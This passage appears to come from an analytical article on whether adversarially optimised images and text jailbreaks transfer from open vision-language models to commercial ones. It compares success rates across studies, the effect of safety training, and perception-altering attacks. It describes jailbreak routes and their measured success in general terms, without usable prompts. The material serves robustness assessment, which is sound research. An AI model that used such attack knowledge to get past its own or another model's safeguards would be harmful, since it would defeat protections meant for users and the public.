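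Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations with identical parameters. Fable is available to the public and has extra safeguards that block some tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in these areas and is available only to approved users. Anthropic says Fable's classifiers still block some harmless or borderline uses because the company chose a wide safety margin. It found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

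A tester with access to both configurations could send each the same optimised image and request in one of those areas. If the image worked on Mythos but failed on Fable, the extra safeguards would be the likely reason. If it failed on both, the cause would more likely be the model itself or something else the configurations share, such as image processing.

Instructions outside the model also affect how it responds to harmful requests. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and that the safety instructions on the claude.ai website improved the results. An attack tested through the API, without those instructions, could therefore succeed more often than the same attack on the website.

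Anthropic's current models accept images as well as text, and its Transparency Hub lists both as inputs for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026. In the system card for Fable and Mythos, the section on harmful requests has headings for single-turn, benign and multi-turn tests but none for images. Multimodal tests appear under capabilities and cover skills such as reading charts and operating a computer.

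Public information about monitoring is less complete. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi reports that users of Claude Fable 5 must let the company keep their data for 30 days, and that the service passes a broad range of biology questions to an older model. Stored conversations could help a company find repeated jailbreak attempts from one account. Because the service can switch models, testers may record a refusal from a model they did not mean to test.

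These disclosures concern newer models than the transfer tests, which included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, all from 2025. OpenAI says it used new robustness training for GPT-6 Astra. Independent testers have begun to cover later systems, as in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), which describes existing safety evaluations as fragmented. The transfer rates for the 2025 models may overstate or understate those for their successors.

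### How much alignment tuning contributes

The clearest evidence about alignment tuning comes from text jailbreaks. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) built jailbreaks for 50 harmful requests on Llama 2 7B and tried them on much larger models. Two of those models, Llama 3.1 405B Instruct and Hermes 3 405B, share a base model. Meta gave its Instruct version extensive safety training, while the developers of Hermes fine-tuned theirs "without any safety considerations".

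The jailbreaks transferred least to Llama 3.1 Instruct. They transferred more to Hermes, which has the same architecture, size and pretraining, so the difference must come from later training. Safety training is the most obvious explanation, although the two models' other fine-tuning also differed.

Llama 3.1 Instruct resisted the jailbreaks better than any GPT model tested. Anyone can download Llama's parameters, so transferred attacks can fail even when a model's parameters are not secret.

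This comparison cannot show exactly how much safety training reduces transfer. A model without safety training may answer many harmful requests without a jailbreak, so a high success rate on Hermes may partly come from requests the model would have answered anyway.

The comparison also doesn't settle how much alignment tuning protects against images. Refusals learned from text carry over only partly to images, so the benefit could be smaller. But the typed requests in both image studies were openly harmful, and text alignment should help a model refuse those regardless of the accompanying image. A matching experiment with images would use two vision-language models that share an encoder, connector and base language model, and differ only in safety training.

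### Attacks that do reach commercial models

Other studies report much higher success rates. *Multi-Faceted Attack*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper by Yang, Wang and colleagues, reports 52.8 per cent success on commercial models for an attack that combines text and images. It also reports that a single image built on one model's encoder raised average success on six open models from 17.5 to 59.6 per cent. Content-based attacks need no transfer, and human judges in the same study rated them successful on between 0 and 55 per cent of requests, depending on the attack and the commercial model. Boreiko and colleagues found that text jailbreaks built on the small Llama 2 7B often worked on GPT models too.

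The 52.8 per cent figure is consistent with the low rates for optimised images alone, because the text may account for most of the effect. Yang, Wang and colleagues measured the image's separate effect only on open models. On commercial models, human judges rated an older kind of optimised image successful on 0 to 25 per cent of requests, again without a baseline.

The result for a single encoder is harder to reconcile with the failures that Schaeffer and colleagues found, because it does include a baseline. Excluding the model that supplied the encoder, the average rate for the other five still rose from 14.5 to 53.5 per cent. Both results could be right, since Schaeffer and colleagues used a single optimisation method and accepted that another might do better. The effect also varied widely between models. For Llama 3.2 Vision the rate rose only from 10.0 to 17.5 per cent, a difference of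 three answers if the test used 40 requests, as the rates imply. The finding is good evidence that some images transfer between open models, but weaker evidence that they would transfer to a commercial model with an unknown encoder.

### Changing what a model perceives

Some altered images change what a model perceives without making it more willing to answer harmful requests. A customer might send a bookshop's AI assistant an altered photograph that makes it mistake one novel's cover for another. The assistant would then name the wrong author, but it could still refuse to reveal how either novel ends.

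Mistakes in perception seem to transfer more easily than jailbreaks. Images designed to cause any wrong caption worked well across models with related encoders, and in 2016 a commercial image classifier mislabeled some altered images. A successful attack of this kind on a commercial model would show that its descriptions of images are unreliable, but not that it would help with harmful requests.

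The two effects can still interact. If the harm is only in the image, a model that misreads the image may miss a reason to refuse, but it may also lose the information it needs to give a harmful answer. But a separate image filter in front of the model could misread an image that the model reads correctly. Tests should therefore record how the model describes the image as well as whether it complies.

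### Low transfer and overall robustness

A model that resists transferred images can still be vulnerable to other attacks, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B shows. Even with 100 images per request, images built on LLaVA-1.5 succeeded on only 5 per cent of MaliciousInstruct requests and 2 per cent of AdvBench requests. Attacks that rely on wording and on what the pictures show succeeded against the same model nearly 60 per cent of the time on both MMJailBench and HoliSafe. The requests and judges differ, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

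For GPT-5, the rates were low on both kinds of test when each request had one version. But trying all 60 versions in MMJailBench would have produced a harmful answer for at least 16 per cent of the goals, whereas trying up to 100 optimised images per request succeeded on at most 3 per cent, even with FORCE. An attacker with limited attempts would have little reason to choose optimised images.

A model that resists transferred attacks may still be weak against attacks built directly on it. The strongest text attack that Boreiko and colleagues tested succeeded on 97 per cent of requests when they built it against the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The version that resisted transferred jailbreaks so well is from the same family but about 50 times larger. In the image tests, standard optimisation also almost always worked on the source model.

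Low transfer is therefore evidence about one attack route, in which someone builds an image on a public model and tries it on another. This evidence is useful because that route is the only way to use an optimised image against a model whose internals are secret and whose answers reveal little about them. But the protection depends partly on the attacker's lack of access, and would shrink if the parameters leaked or the company released a closely related model. To find out how the model itself responds to optimised images, the company would have to build them using the model's own parameters and test them with the outer safeguards switched off.
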